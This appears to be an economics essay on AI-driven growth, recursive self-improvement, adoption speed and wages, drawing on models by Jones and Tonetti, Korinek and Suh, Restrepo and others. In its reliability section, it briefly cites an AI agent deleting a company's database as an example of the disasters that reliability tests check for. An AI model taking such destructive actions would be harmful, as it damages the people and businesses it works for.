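Jones and Tonetti report that information technology's share of American business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3 per cent. Computing power grew enormously over the same period, but its price fell even faster. If computers could easily have replaced everything else, businesses would have spent a growing share of their money on them.

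To measure how much automation has contributed to growth, they split productivity growth (the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain) into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks, along with all other sources of growth. For American private business since 1950 the numbers are

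−0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6 ≈ 1.2 per cent a year

Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs, and nearly all productivity growth came from this difference. But that growth depended largely on machines taking over new tasks. If businesses had stopped automating tasks in 1950 while existing machines kept getting better, they would have lost 87 per cent of the productivity growth that followed. If the computer industry had stopped automating tasks in 1987, it would have lost only 20 per cent.

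The weak point is the data on automation, on which most of the result depends. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and rate how automated each task was in each decade. They call this a "heroic measurement". If automation was actually half as fast as these ratings imply, the estimated gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

The idea of weak links does not depend on those ratings, however. Suppose AI could do some set of tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy, output rises by a factor of

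(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

This is the formula Benjamin Jones uses to calculate the limits on faster research, applied to the whole economy. Software makes up about 2 per cent of American output. Labour earns about two-thirds of income, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of labour's share pays for mental work that someone could do on a computer.

| Elasticity σ | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite mental work |
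|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Even a 19 per cent gain would nearly double the usual growth rate if it came over ten years. The figures are also too low in one respect, because they leave out that people whose tasks AI had taken over could move to the remaining ones. The estimated gain from software covers only what software does now. If AI research produces programs that can drive lorries or run a warehouse, the relevant share is much larger than 2 per cent.

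The most cautious forecasts use similar arithmetic. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks that AI would profitably affect within ten years, about 5 per cent, by an average cost saving of about 14 per cent. This gave a productivity gain of roughly 0.7 per cent over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of these inputs and got about 0.7 points a year, ten times as much. Acemoglu's calculation covers AI's use in existing tasks but not how it might affect research, so it does not show whether a feedback loop would change the result.

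### Growth that explodes slowly

Jones and Tonetti's model includes a feedback loop in which automation raises output, part of the output pays for research, and research improves the machines so that they can take over more tasks. The model assumes that research has steep diminishing returns (r = 1/3) and that tasks are strong complements (σ = 0.3). They ran one version that assumes machines will keep improving as fast as they have across American business, and another that assumes machines everywhere will improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

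| | Machines improve as in business generally | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of machines over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Strength of the loop (Φ) | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth of income per person | 2.5% by 2075 | nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income in 2060 | 13% above the old trend | infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

Jones and Tonetti use Φ to measure how strongly growth feeds on itself. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes even without a rising population. Growth speeds up even in the first version, so they do not simply project the past 150 years forward, but people looking at the economic statistics in 2040 would hardly notice the acceleration. Whether the last 3 per cent of tasks can ever be automated makes no visible difference for 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines can do every task and eventually falls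 to about 0.5 per cent a year if they cannot.

These projections are still being revised. In the January draft, with σ at 0.5, Jones and Tonetti found that income would be 4 per cent above trend in 2040 and 19 per cent above it in 2060. When they added a one-time, permanent 25 per cent increase in research productivity from AI, the 2040 figure rose to 22 per cent. In Jones's slides from May, growth in the faster version reaches 13 per cent by 2040 instead of nearly 10. A modest change in how much AI helps research therefore matters much more than one would expect from the small headline figures.

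A simplified equation from the January draft helps to explain why an explosion can be so slow. If a quantity now grows at a rate g and the loop has strength Φ, the time until it becomes infinite is

1 / ((Φ − 1) × g)

The strength of the feedback loop, Φ, determines whether growth explodes, but the date depends just as much on the starting growth rate. If Φ is 1.4 and growth starts at 1.4 per cent a year, growth takes about 180 years to explode. AI software has been improving about 2.5-fold a year, a continuous growth rate of about 92 per cent. Starting from that rate with the same Φ, it would take less than three years.

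Much of the difference between the forecasts comes from how the models treat ideas. Jones and Tonetti have a single stock of ideas that grows by 1 per cent a year and improves every kind of machine. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that such a model cannot represent AI improving itself, because it does not distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas. In Davidson and colleagues' model, software is a separate sector, so it can advance faster than the others and speed up progress in chips and growth in output. Coey adds that companies would direct their research at whichever tasks were holding them back, and that AI might itself change how hard ideas are to find. These criticisms are fair, although Coey concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

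The other big difference is how fast machines take over the remaining human tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over about 1.7 per cent of those tasks each year since 1950, a rate that halves the human share in about 40 years. In the computer industry the rate was 4.2 per cent, which halves it in about 16 years. The share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads seems to have risen far faster recently. But Jones and Tonetti count a task as automated only when no people are involved, and by that standard Anthropic's figure for August was zero.

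Their data also end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from language models. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes this objection and predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. This assumes that by around 2030 robots will do general work about as well as a typical person. After that, the weak links limiting growth would be things like energy instead of human labour. Jones and Tonetti's slower version implies that such robots will not arrive until the 2040s or later, and Bayesian Investor thinks this difference explains nearly all of the disagreement about growth. That seems right, but the 2030 date is one blogger's guess, and historical data on automation cannot confirm it.

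*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which companies gather data as they produce, and the data help machines do more. Even when automation is heading for completion, the share of tasks done by people shrinks ever more slowly, so machines can take a very long time to reach the last ones. Growth in this model is still explosive once capital can accumulate.

Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth. He expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He and those who expect growth to explode within years disagree mainly about when it will happen.

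### Research or the rest of the economy

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that this debate gives research too much attention. They expect AI to raise growth mainly by doing ordinary jobs across the economy. They attribute only about 20 per cent of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988 to research and development, and much of the rest to investment in more and better equipment and to firms learning from more productive competitors. American spending is split similarly, with about $5 trillion a year going into capital and $1 trillion into research.

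They also doubt that AI research would be automated early. That work requires using computers reliably, planning over long periods and judging which ideas are worth pursuing. An AI system with those skills could already do many other office jobs, so AI would probably have spread widely by then. Research in fields such as biology also needs laboratory work, which is harder to automate. They think an explosion through software alone is possible but unlikely, because better algorithms cannot easily make up for a shortage of chips and data.

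The 20 per cent figure probably understates research's contribution. Companies buy new machines partly because research has made them better, and in Zeira's formula a 1 per cent gain in technology leads to enough new investment to raise output by 1.5 per cent or more. Formal research budgets also leave out many of the improvements that firms make on the job. More importantly, a technology's average past contribution does not show what would happen if one of its inputs became a thousand times as abundant.

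Davidson's work offers a reply to the point about software. In their 2025 article on AI progress after automation, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill treated chip technology and chip production as further loops that could drive acceleration alongside software. In the later model with Halperin and colleagues, the economy just reaches the threshold when AI takes over 13 per cent of everything. At that point, research of various kinds contributes 87 per cent of the loop's strength, and the production of goods and services contributes the other 13 per cent. Broad automation could therefore account for most of the extra output in the early years, as Erdil and Barnett expect, while research could determine whether growth keeps accelerating.

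There are also reasons to expect AI companies to automate their own research before most office work. They know the work well, have detailed records of it to train on, and pay their researchers so much that even expensive AI systems would be worth using. Few regulations require a person to do the job. Failure also matters less in research than in surgery or accounting, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones. The 2026 figures from Anthropic and OpenAI fit this view so far, though people still do most of the work that requires planning and judgement, the skills Erdil and Barnett emphasise.

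### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow and broad AI capabilities. Narrow capabilities, such as making code run faster or finding a better way to train a model, feed back into AI research. Broad ones, such as dealing with customers, managing a project or repairing a machine, raise output across the economy. A better algorithm may improve both kinds, though not necessarily equally.

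Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency doubles the amount of useful AI research a company can do, but raises output in the rest of the economy by only 2 per cent. After ten doublings, the company can do about a thousand times as much research, while output in the rest of the economy is 22 per cent higher. If r is above 1, AI research will have been accelerating throughout, even though economic growth might be little higher than in a good decade.

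The software loop can run without raising economic output, because it runs entirely inside a few companies. AI research is such a small part of the economy that even performing it perfectly would add little to output directly. Output would grow much faster only if the research produced AI that is good at something other than AI research.

A narrow acceleration would be fragile, however. If output does not rise, the economic loop contributes nothing, and neither does chip research unless the same narrow skills help with it. Davidson and colleagues' condition then reduces to the software term, f_S/β_S. With full automation and a β_S of 1, this term equals exactly 1, so any acceleration would require an r for software above 1. The companies would also need investors to keep paying for computing power that earned little. Narrow skills might also run out of easy gains, and further progress would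 then depend on the kinds of judgement and debugging at which AI is still weak.

If AI research does require those broader skills, an AI system that has fully automated it should also be useful in many other jobs, and AI's capabilities in AI research and in other work would rise together.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, found that experts' economic forecasts differed mainly because the experts disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Disagreement about the pace of AI progress mattered less. Two economists could therefore agree on when AI will automate its own research and still expect very different growth rates ten years later.

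## Whether adoption would still take decades

One source of such disagreement is how quickly businesses will put AI to use. The standard example of slow adoption is the electric motor. American factories probably began to drive machinery with electricity in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison first sold electric power, but productivity in manufacturing did not surge until the 1920s.

### How factories switched to electricity

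A factory of the 1880s usually had one large steam engine or water wheel. As Devine (1983) explains in *From Shafts to Wires*, the engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the power to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

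At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. In the 1890s some factories gave each group of machines its own motor, so that workers could switch off a group when nobody needed it. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. But fuel was at most about 3 per cent of the cost of production, so total costs fell by less than 1 per cent.

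The large gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Without shafts overhead, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work and use cranes to move heavy parts. Workers had better light and cleaner air, and could change a machine's speed without shifting a belt. In 1901 the Columbia University professor F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output rose by 20 to 30 per cent or more with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. The firms that reported were probably those with the best results, but the gain was far larger than any possible saving on coal.

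Devine gives electric motors' share of the total capacity for driving factory machinery:

| Year | Share driven by electric motors |
|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% |
| 1909 | just under 25% |
| 1919 | 53% |
| 1929 | 78% |

The economist Paul David used this history in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity growth. His main explanation for the slow switch to electricity, which Pethokoukis (2023) quotes in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, is that replacing factories that still worked was unprofitable. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design electric factories for many industries and places.

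Suppliers had to change too. Toolmakers needed to redesign their machines to take motors, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their products. In 1909 factories still generated most of their motors' electricity themselves, which many small firms could not afford to do. Utilities then built larger power stations, and by 1919 they powered more than half of the motors. Some owners kept their old shafts much longer. Devine mentions a shoe factory in Maine that turned its shafts with electricity until 1962.

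David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, measured the effect of electricity on American manufacturing. For about three decades, output had grown less than 1 per cent a year faster than the combined inputs of labour and capital. Between 1919 and 1929 the difference was more than 5 per cent a year, and productivity growth rose in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. Electricity was one cause, and another was that employers had more reason to save labour. The war and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher relative to prices than a decade earlier.

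Some of these causes of delay hardly apply to AI. A business can use an AI system over the internet without replacing its building or machinery. It still has to work out which tasks to hand over, who will check the results and how the rest of the organisation should change.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor use electricity as a model for AI. They call AI "normal" but expect it, over decades, to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

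In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan describes four stages through which a new AI method affects the economy. Researchers first develop a capability, such as a language model's ability to write code. Companies then turn it into a product, such as a coding agent, and early adopters learn to use the product well. In the last stage, adaptation, whole organisations, professions and laws change to make full use of it. Narayanan thinks adaptation takes decades and has not really started even in software engineering, where people took up AI early. He guesses that businesses will eventually make their own software, tailored to each team, instead of buying the same program as everyone else.

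In a September 2025 guide to their argument, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious. Better computers have not solved the problem, because the obstacle is getting institutions to change.

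For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their framework. But if many large firms reorganised themselves around AI within a few years, the framework would be wrong about the stage that matters most.

### Whether a laboratory milestone would change this

Narayanan applied the framework to recursive self-improvement in a July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. In the published text, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), he defends the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity" and names recursive self-improvement as a possible cause of one. A footnote in the earlier guide contains a similar admission. But Narayanan also argues that nothing an AI company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly transform the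 economy.

These positions are compatible because recursive self-improvement can mean very different things. It could mean that an AI system proposes thousands of small changes to a model, tests them automatically and keeps the ones that work. Researchers have used simpler software this way for years. It could also mean that AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve AI. Narayanan expects something closer to the first in the near future, because AI is much better at tasks whose results a computer can check. That kind of self-improvement could make models faster and cheaper without giving them better judgement.

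Anthropic suggests that "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile problems, may be another skill that AI lacks at first and later acquires, as it did with explaining jokes. Narayanan's team is running a relevant experiment in which it gives AI agents a few thousand dollars and a research problem that people have solved in unpublished work. The agents cannot look up the answer, and the people who spent months on the problem can judge the agents' work.

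Narayanan also gives poor reliability as a reason for slow adoption. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. The measure of reliability includes whether an agent gets the same task right every time, copes with small changes, recognises its own mistakes and avoids disasters such as deleting a company's database.

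Suppose two AI systems each process 1,000 invoices a day and get 70 per cent of them right. The first always fails on the same kinds of invoice, so staff can handle those 300 themselves and leave the other 700 to the system. The second fails unpredictably, so somebody has to check all 1,000. Most tests of AI agents would give both systems the same score.

Anthropic has seen faster improvement in its own work. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May 2026. But another Claude model judged the results. The success rate also does not show whether the failures were predictable, and with about a quarter of these tasks failing, people still have to look for the failures.

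Narayanan's last reason is that some processes outside the laboratory take a long time no matter how clever the AI is. Testing a new medical treatment often takes thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that Anthropic largely agrees.

Jack Clark of Anthropic told Axios that today's institutions have "very, very narrow pipes" for new drug candidates, and asked how to widen them before AI produces many more. Running more trials at once would increase the number of new drugs but would not shorten the wait for each one. If testing takes ten years, ten times as many trials could give patients ten times as many new drugs a year, but only after ten years.

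Institutions sometimes move much faster. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome, partly because governments paid for doses in advance and companies overlapped the stages of testing. Those trials could measure protection over a few months, but not the effects of taking a drug for decades. The pace of institutions therefore limits adoption less than Narayanan implies where delay comes from money and procedure, but limits it very strongly where people have to wait for the body to respond.

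### Why AI might spread faster than electricity

People who expect rapid adoption can reply that AI could do much of the adapting itself. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company began lending motors to manufacturers and sending engineers to install them for free. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that OpenAI now sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. An AI system able to do those engineers' work could help thousands of customers at once, and every copy could use what the others had learned. This would largely remove the shortage of experienced designers that David says held back electric factories. It would help less with regulation, or with knowledge that experienced staff have never written down.

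AI might act as a worker, not only as a tool. Companies regularly hire people without redesigning how they work, and they would not need a redesign for an AI system that could follow the same instructions and use the same software as a new colleague. Narayanan compares this "drop-in replacement" to putting an electric motor where a factory's steam engine had been, and says that swap did not work.

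That comparison leaves out the size of the saving. Using a motor to turn the shafts saved coal, but coal was a small part of a factory's costs. Labour is a much larger cost, so an AI that could take over whole jobs would save a great deal even if the firm changed nothing else. But it would have to be reliable enough to work without someone checking everything it did.

Better AI can also make reorganisation more worthwhile. Suppose reorganising a department costs $1 million. If AI then saves $50,000 a year, the firm needs 20 years to recover the cost and will probably put off the change. If a better system saves $500,000 a year, the firm recovers the cost in two years. Hybrid corn likewise spread faster where it was more profitable. Many obstacles lie outside AI systems, as Narayanan and Kapoor rightly say, but how hard people try to remove them depends partly on what the systems can do.

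Some of the change may come from new companies. Electric utilities found it easier to sell power to firms building new factories than to firms that already had generators. A new company can organise itself around AI from the start, and setting up a software or accounting firm takes far less time and money than building a factory. Anthropic says a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of one with 1,000. If this is even partly true, older firms will have to adapt or lose customers.

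### How far AI had spread by late 2026

AI has reached people faster than electricity did. In 1900, about twenty years after the invention of the light bulb, only 3 per cent of American homes had electric lighting. ChatGPT had 100 million users about two months after its release in November 2022. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one person in seven.

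Narayanan and Kapoor object that having access to a technology is not the same as using it well. Nearly a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. But the example also supports the other side, because use of these models rose dramatically in August 2025, when GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically. OpenAI had removed a barrier to adoption with a single product release.

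Businesses have been slower than individuals to adopt AI. A quarter of American businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), although the share is above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily.

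Even fewer companies report effects on profits. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 per cent of companies said AI had affected their operating profit, a share that had not grown. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten saw no effect from AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

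So far, these figures fit the framework well. Models improved enormously while the share of companies seeing an effect on profit stayed the same, which suggests that capability was not the main thing holding companies back. If AI were already doing most of the work of adoption, or replacing whole workers, more of them should have seen profits change.

However, the surveys look back over years in which AI systems were much weaker. Agents that can complete a day's work are recent, and McKinsey published its results in August. Pethokoukis also points out that learning to use a new technology can make productivity look worse at first, because firms pay for the change before they benefit from it. One would therefore expect flat profits in 2026 whether adaptation takes decades or has just begun and will take five years. A better test will be whether the share of firms with higher profits rises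 over the next year or two, now that capable agents are available.

### Companies that adopt their own technology

AI laboratories can adopt AI much faster than other businesses because they make it themselves. Their staff can use a new model before anyone outside can buy it. If it does their work badly, they can tell the people who train it, who can make the next version better at that work. The same company controls both the technology and how its work is reorganised to use it, and most of that work is already done on computers.

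In the stages Narayanan and Kapoor describe, developers need feedback from real use before they can make further progress. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains that this feedback arrives slowly outside the laboratory, because customers first have to buy a product and learn to use it. It can arrive sooner in AI research, where the developers are also the customers.

In a similar case from electrification, the first large plant to drive groups of machines with separate motors was probably General Electric's in Schenectady, New York. By 1892 it had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting, and the company's salesmen could point to the results. Yet electric motors did not supply half of the machine power in American manufacturing until about 27 years later. Unlike AI that automates AI research, motors could not design better motors, so General Electric's early use of them did not speed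 up invention.

Claude went from writing very little of Anthropic's new code to writing most of it in about fifteen months, while electric motors took thirty years to make a similar rise in American factories. This comparison exaggerates the difference in pace because it sets one company against a whole country's industry, and a single new factory could run on electricity from the day it opened. But because one organization can adopt a technology faster than an economy can, a few laboratories could automate their research long before most of the economy had adapted to AI.

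### Forecasts that assume a single speed

A forecast needs separate estimates of how fast AI research will speed up and how fast businesses will adapt. Suppose that research becomes ten times as fast in 2028, while a typical firm takes 15 years to reorganise itself around a given kind of AI. By 2030 the laboratories would have made twenty years of progress at the old pace, while the firm would still be adapting to the systems of 2026. A forecaster who looked only at the laboratories would expect far too much economic change by 2030, and one who looked only at business surveys might not notice that research had sped up.

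The speeds of research and adoption affect each other, since investors may stop paying for chips if adoption stays slow for too long. Public opposition can also slow research directly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local objections led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

AI can affect organisations quickly even when they are slow to adopt it. In its first weeks, a project using Anthropic's Mythos Preview to look for security flaws found more than ten thousand serious ones in some of the world's most important software. Organisations that depended on that software had to install the repairs whether or not they used AI themselves. Anthropic reports that the bottleneck is now patching the flaws rather than finding them.

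## Jobs and wages

Slow adoption would give workers more time to adjust to AI, but they would still need other work. In earlier waves of automation, most people eventually found it because new tasks for people kept appearing while machines took over old ones.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, model production as a combination of tasks, each done by either machines or people. When machines take over a task, workers' share of income falls, which they call displacement. When a new task appears that people do better than machines, workers' share rises again, which they call reinstatement.

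Workers' total pay can rise even as their share of output falls, because automation also makes goods cheaper and raises output. It rises if output grows faster than the share shrinks. Acemoglu and Restrepo worry most about what they call "so-so" technologies, which replace people but save little money. A self-checkout till, for example, takes over a cashier's task but barely lowers the price of groceries.

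Using American industry data, they estimate that displacement lowered the demand for labour by 0.48 per cent a year between 1947 and 1987, while reinstatement raised it by 0.47 per cent. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement rose to 0.70 per cent a year and reinstatement fell to 0.35 per cent. They infer these figures from labour's share of each industry's income, so a change in workers' bargaining power could be mistaken for a change in tasks. But if the estimates are roughly right, displacement was outpacing reinstatement well before language models arrived.

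### Where new work comes from

The US Census Bureau uses a list of about 30,000 job titles to classify people's answers about their work. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) compared successive editions of this list to find out when new kinds of work appeared. "Fingernail technician" entered the list in 2000 and "solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. New kinds of work can exist for decades before they are listed. Orville and Wilbur Wright told the 1910 census that they were aeroplane inventors, but "airplane designer" was not on the list until 1950.

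About 60 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that the Census Bureau had added to its list since 1940. The share was 74 per cent among professionals and 46 per cent in production jobs. These figures are approximate. The Bureau doesn't count the people who hold each title, so Autor and colleagues assumed that if a tenth of an occupation's titles are new, a tenth of its workers hold them.

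They also used the text of American patents to separate two kinds of innovation. Some patents resemble the tasks workers do, such as one for a machine that processes mail automatically, while others resemble what an occupation produces, such as one for a method of strengthening fingernails. Occupations with many patents resembling their output gained new titles and more jobs, whereas patents resembling workers' tasks brought no new titles and reduced employment. New work therefore comes from innovations that give people something new to do and from changes in what customers want, not from automation by itself.

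Before 1980, much of the new work was in factories and offices and paid mid-range wages. Since then, most of it has been in well-paid professions, with some in low-paid services, so a machinist who loses a job may not be able to get the better-paid new work.

*What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) uses individual census answers to see who does new work. These workers tend to be younger and better educated than others in the same occupation and industry, and they earn more. The extra pay shrinks as more people learn the new skill, which suggests that employers are paying for scarce expertise. If an AI system could learn a new skill as soon as people did, the skill would never be scarce.

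### Weavers and telephone operators

Handloom weavers show how badly a group of workers can do while the economy as a whole grows. The historian Eric Hobsbawm put a weaver's weekly wage in Bolton, Lancashire, at 33 shillings in 1795, 14 shillings in 1815 and about 5 shillings and 6 pence by the early 1830s. Food became cheaper after 1815, but not nearly enough to make up for the fall in wages.

Power looms cannot explain the early fall in weavers' pay, because they were still rare in 1813. Cheap yarn from the spinning machines had made weavers scarce and well paid, which drew many newcomers into a trade that was easy to learn. Power looms then kept pay from recovering. Yet the number of handloom weavers was still growing in the 1810s, so job counts alone would not have shown the collapse in pay.

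Other workers waited a long time for higher wages too. Robert Allen estimates that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent.

The American telephone company AT&T replaced its operators more abruptly, installing mechanical switches city by city between 1920 and 1940. Autor and colleagues cite research by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross showing that the number of operators in a city fell by 50 to 80 per cent within a decade of the change. Feigenbaum and Gross found that young women who entered the labour market after the change were about as likely to have jobs as those who entered before it, and many worked as secretaries or in restaurants. But women who were already operators were more likely to be in lower-paid work, or out of work, ten years later.

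If people work for about 40 years, roughly 2.5 per cent of an occupation retires each year, so it can shrink at that rate without anyone losing a job. The number of handloom weavers fell by nearly 6 per cent a year between 1820 and 1850. In cities with mechanical switches, the number of telephone operators fell by 7 to 15 per cent a year. AT&T could make some of these reductions without layoffs because most operators were young women who stayed only a few years.

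### Automation at three times the pace

Suppose an economy consists of 100 equally valuable tasks, of which people do 60. Each year machines take over 2 per cent of the tasks that people do, and the same number of new human tasks appear. If an equal number of old machine tasks also become obsolete each year, the total stays at 100 and people continue to do 60 tasks indefinitely, although the tasks themselves change.

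Now suppose that machines take over 6 per cent a year while new tasks still appear at 2 per cent. The number of human tasks shrinks by 4 per cent a year, and after ten years it is

60 × 0.96^10 ≈ 40

| Over ten years | Automation at 2% | Automation at 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that machines take over from people | 12 | 30 |
| New tasks for people | 12 | 10 |
| Tasks that people do at the end | 60 | 40 |

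Suppose the share of tasks done by people falls from 60 to 40 per cent over ten years. If every task earns an equal share of income, labour's share of income also falls from 60 to 40 per cent. Output must then grow by half over the decade, or about 4.1 per cent a year, to keep total pay level. Total pay falls by 19 per cent if output grows at the usual 2 per cent a year, and rises by 73 per cent if output grows at 10 per cent a year.

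Workers therefore do worst if AI takes over their tasks quickly but raises output only a little. The example exaggerates the danger because people tend to spend a larger share of their income on work that machines cannot do. It also understates the danger because total pay could stay level while millions of people had to change occupations.

### What automated AI research would change

Faster AI research could raise the rate of automation in this way, but it would not make people learn any faster. A student who starts a four-year course has to choose a profession based on what AI can do at the time. If AI research became ten times as fast, the field would make forty years of progress at the old pace before the student graduated. Slow adoption would soften the effect but not make the choice of course any easier.

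The supply of new tasks for humans might also run out. Telephone switches could not do secretarial work, so former operators did not have to compete with them for their next job, but an AI system might learn that job too. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, argue that new jobs mostly recombine very small tasks that already existed. For example, prompt engineering, the work of writing instructions for AI, was a new job that combined the existing tasks of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again. If machines can do all the small tasks, they can do a new job that combines them from the start.

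That argument is strong for AI that can do every small task but much weaker for AI that is excellent at some and poor at others, because a person may still have to do the whole job if the AI lacks a single skill. In the example above, people would have 32 tasks instead of 40 if machines also did all the new ones. Over ten years, then, the speed of automation matters more than the loss of new work, although that loss would matter more over time.

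Research has also created new kinds of work, such as the job of wind turbine technician, which exists because research produced wind turbines. If AI systems did the research, a new field might no longer need human specialists to develop it. But the patent evidence suggests that the kind of innovation matters more than who makes it. A new medical treatment discovered by AI could still create work for nurses, whereas a better customer-service model would mostly replace people. Automated AI research produces better AI first, so its early results are more likely to replace people than to create work for them.

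### Four scenarios for wages

Korinek and Suh modeled how wages could change on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task people can do. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines become able to do harder ones over time. Machines and people are interchangeable in automated tasks, but the output of one task is a poor substitute for the output of another (the elasticity of substitution is 0.5). They also assume that everyone keeps working at whatever wage the market pays, so in their model automation can lower wages but can't cause unemployment.

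Wages in the model depend on a race between automation and investment. As long as many tasks need people, labour is scarce, and more machines make it more valuable. But if machines can do nearly everything, too many people are left for the few remaining human tasks. Some of them have to compete with machines directly, and the wage drops to what a machine earns for the same work. With K units of capital and L units of labour, this happens when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches

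K / (K + L)

Korinek and Suh start with 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour, so the tipping point is initially 4.6/5.6, or 82 per cent, and rises as people invest in more machines. They take the dates in their two AGI scenarios from Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate that AGI was 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
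| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail left over | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The starting values imply an initial wage of 1.40 and a wage of 0.50 after the collapse, a fall of 64 per cent. In the two AGI scenarios, output then grows by 18 per cent a year, but all the growth goes to the owners of capital.

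These four scenarios leave out automated research. When Korinek and Suh add it, wages recover, because better technology lets a person produce more even when competing with machines. Wages would take about 11 years to return to their old level if technology improved by 10 per cent a year after the collapse, and two and a half years if it improved by 50 per cent a year. AI that automates AI research could therefore bring on the collapse sooner but also shorten it.

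This result depends on nothing else being scarce. In another version, resources in fixed supply, such as land and minerals, earn a tenth of all income. Wages then peak after about ten years and decline even under business as usual, because the scarcity holds back investment while automation continues. Korinek and Suh think both forces would operate, but they did not combine them in one model, so it is unclear which would be stronger.

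### Wages at the price of computing power

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what people would earn in the long run if AI could do all valuable work with enough computing power, and computing power grew without limit. Restrepo assumes competitive markets and, in the main model, no other scarce resources. Some work, such as producing food and energy, is a bottleneck, meaning the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Other work, perhaps including hospitality and the arts, is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing even if the amount of that work stays fixed.

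Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may continue to do some of it alongside them. They may also leave some supplementary work entirely to people. In either case,

highest possible wage = price of computing power × computing power needed to do the same work

If a firm can rent enough computing power to do an accountant's daily work for $150, it will not pay an accountant more than $150 a day for long. Wages stay above zero because a person who does the work frees computing power for other uses. But total computing power keeps growing while the value of human work has an upper limit, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

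Better AI software affects both parts of the formula. If every task needed half as much computing power, each unit of computing power would produce and be worth twice as much, so the ceiling on wages would stay the same. But if AI became more efficient only at accounting, the ceiling would fall for accountants and hardly change for anyone else. AI research has so far produced uneven progress, which is therefore the greater threat to particular groups of workers.

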